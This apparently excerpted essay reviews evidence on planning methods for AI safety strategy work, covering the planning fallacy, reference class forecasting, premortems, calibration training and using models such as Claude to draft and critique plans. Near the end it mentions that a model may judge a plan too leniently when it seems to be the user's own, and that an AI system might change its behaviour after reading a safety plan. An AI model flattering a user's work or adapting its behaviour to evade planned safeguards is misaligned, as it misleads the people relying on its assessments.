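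The extra hope may do harm as well as good. Hope helps a student who can pass her exam if she studies, but it could keep a foundation working for years on a treaty that no government will sign. The Association for Psychological Science's *Trying to Get Ahead?* suggests that someone who plans backward from the goal assumes she has reached it, while someone who starts from the present has to think about what might stop her. Wiese and colleagues expected backward planners to anticipate more obstacles, and found this in their first two experiments but not in the two with real projects.

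None of these experiments really tests backward chaining as AI safety planners use it. A student already knows the steps for writing a paper and only has to list them in a different order. The hard part of planning a treaty is discovering the steps, and the other government may change them once it sees the draft.

### Forecasting from similar projects

The planning fallacy, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in 1979, is people's tendency to underestimate how long a task will take even though they know that similar tasks have taken longer. In Wiese and colleagues' last experiment, people predicted 17.4 hours of work and needed 17.3, but they expected to finish 3.3 days before the deadline and finished only 2.2 days before it. They had apparently allowed enough time for the work itself but too little for interruptions, other duties and procrastination.

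Making a plan more detailed doesn't reliably help. In Wiese and colleagues' review of earlier work, dividing a task into smaller parts and asking people to think about obstacles both had mixed results. Sometimes a detailed plan made people more optimistic, perhaps because it described everything going well.

A more promising remedy, called reference class forecasting, is to set the plan aside and look at how long comparable projects took. The same review cites evidence that it has reduced delays and cost overruns in large construction projects. In an experiment on smaller tasks, people prompted to use their own past finishing times made unbiased predictions.

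Suppose the foundation's staff expect inspections to begin within three years of the first draft of their treaty. They look up eight earlier agreements and find that the same process took 2, 3, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12 and 20 years. (These figures are invented.) Only three of the eight took three years or less, so the staff should start from a chance of about 38% rather than from their own timetable. But the list includes only agreements that governments completed. If governments abandoned another eight, the chance falls to three in sixteen, or about 19%.

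The choice of comparison therefore matters a great deal, and Wiese and colleagues warn that people can rarely find a good set of comparable projects. For example, no earlier treaty limited a technology on which companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Comparing with past projects is more useful for ordinary parts of the plan, such as how long it takes to hire an engineer or get a meeting with a minister, because many people have done them before.

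### The 30% claim about premortems

In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and explains why. A 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington found that people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who imagined that it might happen. The researchers didn't assess whether the reasons were any good, so the extra ones could all be wrong. But the psychologist Gary Klein cited the study in a well-known 2007 article to claim that premortems make people 30% better at correctly identifying the causes of future outcomes, and advocates of the technique often say the same. Collins compared the claim with the study in *The premortem* and found this discrepancy.

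Some better evidence exists, but not much. Collins describes a 2010 experiment by Veinott and colleagues in which 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu epidemic. A premortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its drawbacks or listing its pros and cons. In 2016, Gallop and Bischoff gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. Teams of four to six had 45 minutes to find risks and recommend changes.

 

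Independent experts who did not know which method each team had used judged that the premortem teams found more risks that were both original and plausible than the brainstorming teams did. The premortem teams also proposed better changes to the plan. But the 101 participants formed only about 17 to 25 teams, so a few good teams could have affected the result.

Premortems can also lead people to blame failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck. Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, found this tendency in three experiments and a pilot with 2,345 people, who predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Imagining failure made participants less overconfident but no more likely to do anything to improve their results. A foundation could guard against this tendency by requiring everyone to include at least one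 mistake by the foundation among the causes they imagine.

The torpedo experiment is the closest of these to AI safety, because the participants were experienced and the plan was unfamiliar. But an AI system, unlike a torpedo, might change its behaviour after reading the plan. A premortem is still worth an hour, as long as nobody treats the number of problems listed as a measure of safety.

### What forecasting training does

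Overconfidence is easier to measure than strategic skill. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. The officials estimated the chances that statements were true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. When they gave a statement a 90% chance, it was true only 57% of the time.

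Friedman measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability someone gives a statement and its truth value (1 if true, 0 if false). Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The average official scored 0.28, and 68% of officials would have done better by answering 50% to everything.

Before taking the survey, a randomly chosen group of officials spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident. Their average score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others, an improvement of about 6% (lower is better). Nearly all of the improvement came from greater caution. This is a good result for two minutes of reading, but the group still scored worse than 0.25. Each official took only one survey, so nobody knows whether the benefit lasted.

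The Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament on world politics, tested a longer form of training, a one-hour online course on reducing cognitive biases. Friedman reports that the project's forecasters were moderately overconfident, since events they gave a 95% chance happened about 85% of the time. The organisers randomly assigned some of them to the course, and this group forecast significantly better than the rest. The project also identified training methods with lasting benefits.

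Overconfidence can be disastrous for a plan with many conditions. Eight independent conditions at 90% each, as in the earlier example, have a 43% chance of all holding. If the planner is as overconfident as Friedman's officials, and each condition really has a 57% chance, the chance of all eight holding is about 1%. A careful planner will probably be less overconfident than someone answering a quick survey, but she should check that she is before relying on her estimates.

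A planner should score her own forecasts before following Friedman's advice to treat 90% as closer to 60%. If she is underconfident, moving her estimates towards 50% would make them less accurate. Friedman cites an analysis of 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit, which found that the forecasts were underconfident. Those analysts were doing their real jobs and had time to think.

Friedman also found that officials were too ready to believe whatever statement they were shown. For example, half of them might estimate the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and the other half the chance that Boko Haram had killed more. The two average estimates should add up to 100%, but across 280 such questions they added up to 110%. The foundation could ask one adviser how likely a ministry is to back the treaty and another how likely it is not to. If the answers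 are 70% and 50%, the foundation shouldn't base a plan on the 70% estimate.

Forecasting training seems the most likely of these methods to transfer, because overconfidence is a habit people carry from one subject to another. It should help most with questions that are resolved within months, such as whether a bill gets through committee. It helps less with whether people can align superintelligence, because forecasters won't find out how accurate they were in time to learn from it. It also doesn't teach people which questions to ask.

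### Five skills to practise

Strategy work uses several skills that people can practise separately, and someone may be good at one and poor at another.

| Skill | Exercise | Sign that it is lacking |
|---|---|---|
| Causal reasoning | Divide a possible disaster into steps and name a measure that would block each. A colleague plays the attacker and tries to get round them | One move by the attacker defeats every measure |
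| Calibrated estimation | Give probabilities for 40 events that will be settled within three months, then score them | Three or more out of ten "90%" predictions fail |
| Interviewing | After a call, summarise the expert's view in five sentences and ask the expert to correct it | The expert keeps correcting the main point, or nothing in the notes surprised the interviewer |
| Knowledge of institutions | List everyone who must agree before a ministry can send one inspector abroad, then show the list to a former official | The plan says "the government will act" and names no office |
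| Willingness to drop a plan | Write the best case for the approach she likes least, and have one of its supporters judge it | Her reasons for the plan keep changing but the plan never does |

The evidence above supports only the estimation exercise. The others are sensible ways to get quick feedback, but they may not make anyone a better strategist. Three or more failures in ten predictions made with 90% confidence can be a false sign of overconfidence, because a perfectly calibrated person would see that many about 7% of the time. Someone as overconfident as Friedman's officials would see about four on average, so 40 or 50 predictions would usually be enough to tell the two people apart.

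BlueDot suggests a useful version of the last exercise, in which a planner notes whether her plans usually concentrate AI development or spread it out, whether they rely on cooperation or competition, and whether one country could carry them out alone. She then writes the strongest plan she can for a combination she normally avoids. She can also collect the best arguments that AI will turn out fine and ask what would make each more likely to be true. For example, if someone argues that customers will demand safe products, she could look for ways to strengthen that demand, including for AI that companies use only internally.

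### Using AI systems to plan

AI systems can do some of the work. A member of BlueDot's staff spent more than 100 hours on AI safety strategy and used Anthropic's Claude for part of it. Given a risk such as AI-assisted terrorism, Claude described the concrete harms, invented distinct scenarios, divided each into steps and proposed measures to block every step. About five risks produced some 25 scenarios, 125 steps and potentially thousands of measures, which is too much to do comfortably by hand.

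Claude produced acceptable first drafts, especially when prompted to define the harms before inventing scenarios. But it strongly favoured small fixes over changes that would address many problems at once, and the results were often generally good actions without a clear plan. The measures were extremely difficult to combine into a strategy because some conflicted, such as restricting open models and spreading access to AI, while others worked on different timescales or needed incompatible institutions.

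Today's models are more capable than the ones BlueDot used, so they may do better at this, but part of the problem was the method. A terrorist attack has a fairly clear sequence of steps, while people could lose control of AI gradually, through many failures that make each other worse. Listing a fix for each failure misses how the failures interact, whether a person or a model writes the list. BlueDot got more useful ideas by working back from a few large milestones, such as making AI controllable and then making sure that companies use only controllable AI.

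A model can also criticise a plan. The foundation could ask it to play a government that wants to sign the treaty and find the easiest way to cheat. It could then ask a former inspector whether the method would work at a real site. It helps to present the plan as somebody else's, because a model may be too lenient if the plan appears to be the user's own. Five models are less independent than five experts, because they have been trained on much of the same text and may miss the same problems.

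The foundation can run its own test of forecasting skill. Staff and a model separately give probabilities for the plan's signposts, and somebody scores both each quarter. Suppose the staff give each of a set of events a 90% chance, the model gives each 70%, and 60% of them happen. The staff's Brier score is 0.33 and the model's is 0.25 (lower is better), so the foundation should give the model's estimates more weight on questions of that kind. The questions must be about future events, because a model may have read how past ones turned out.

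Strategic judgement is harder to test, but the foundation's unpublished failures could help. The foundation could give the model the original plans for several abandoned projects, mixed with some that worked, and see whether it identifies the faults that later mattered. If the model does this better than the staff, the staff should let it review new plans before they commit money.

Some decisions would remain with people even if the model did best on every test. The model can estimate how much a halt would reduce the risk of catastrophe, but people have to decide how much freedom they would give up for that reduction. It also can't use what an official told a former inspector in confidence unless somebody enters it, which the foundation may have promised not to do. Planners may also be reluctant to upload a draft treaty that limits AI companies to one of those companies' servers. And if the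 plan exists because people can't yet tell whether advanced models are trustworthy, they shouldn't rely only on a model's assurance that the plan is sound.
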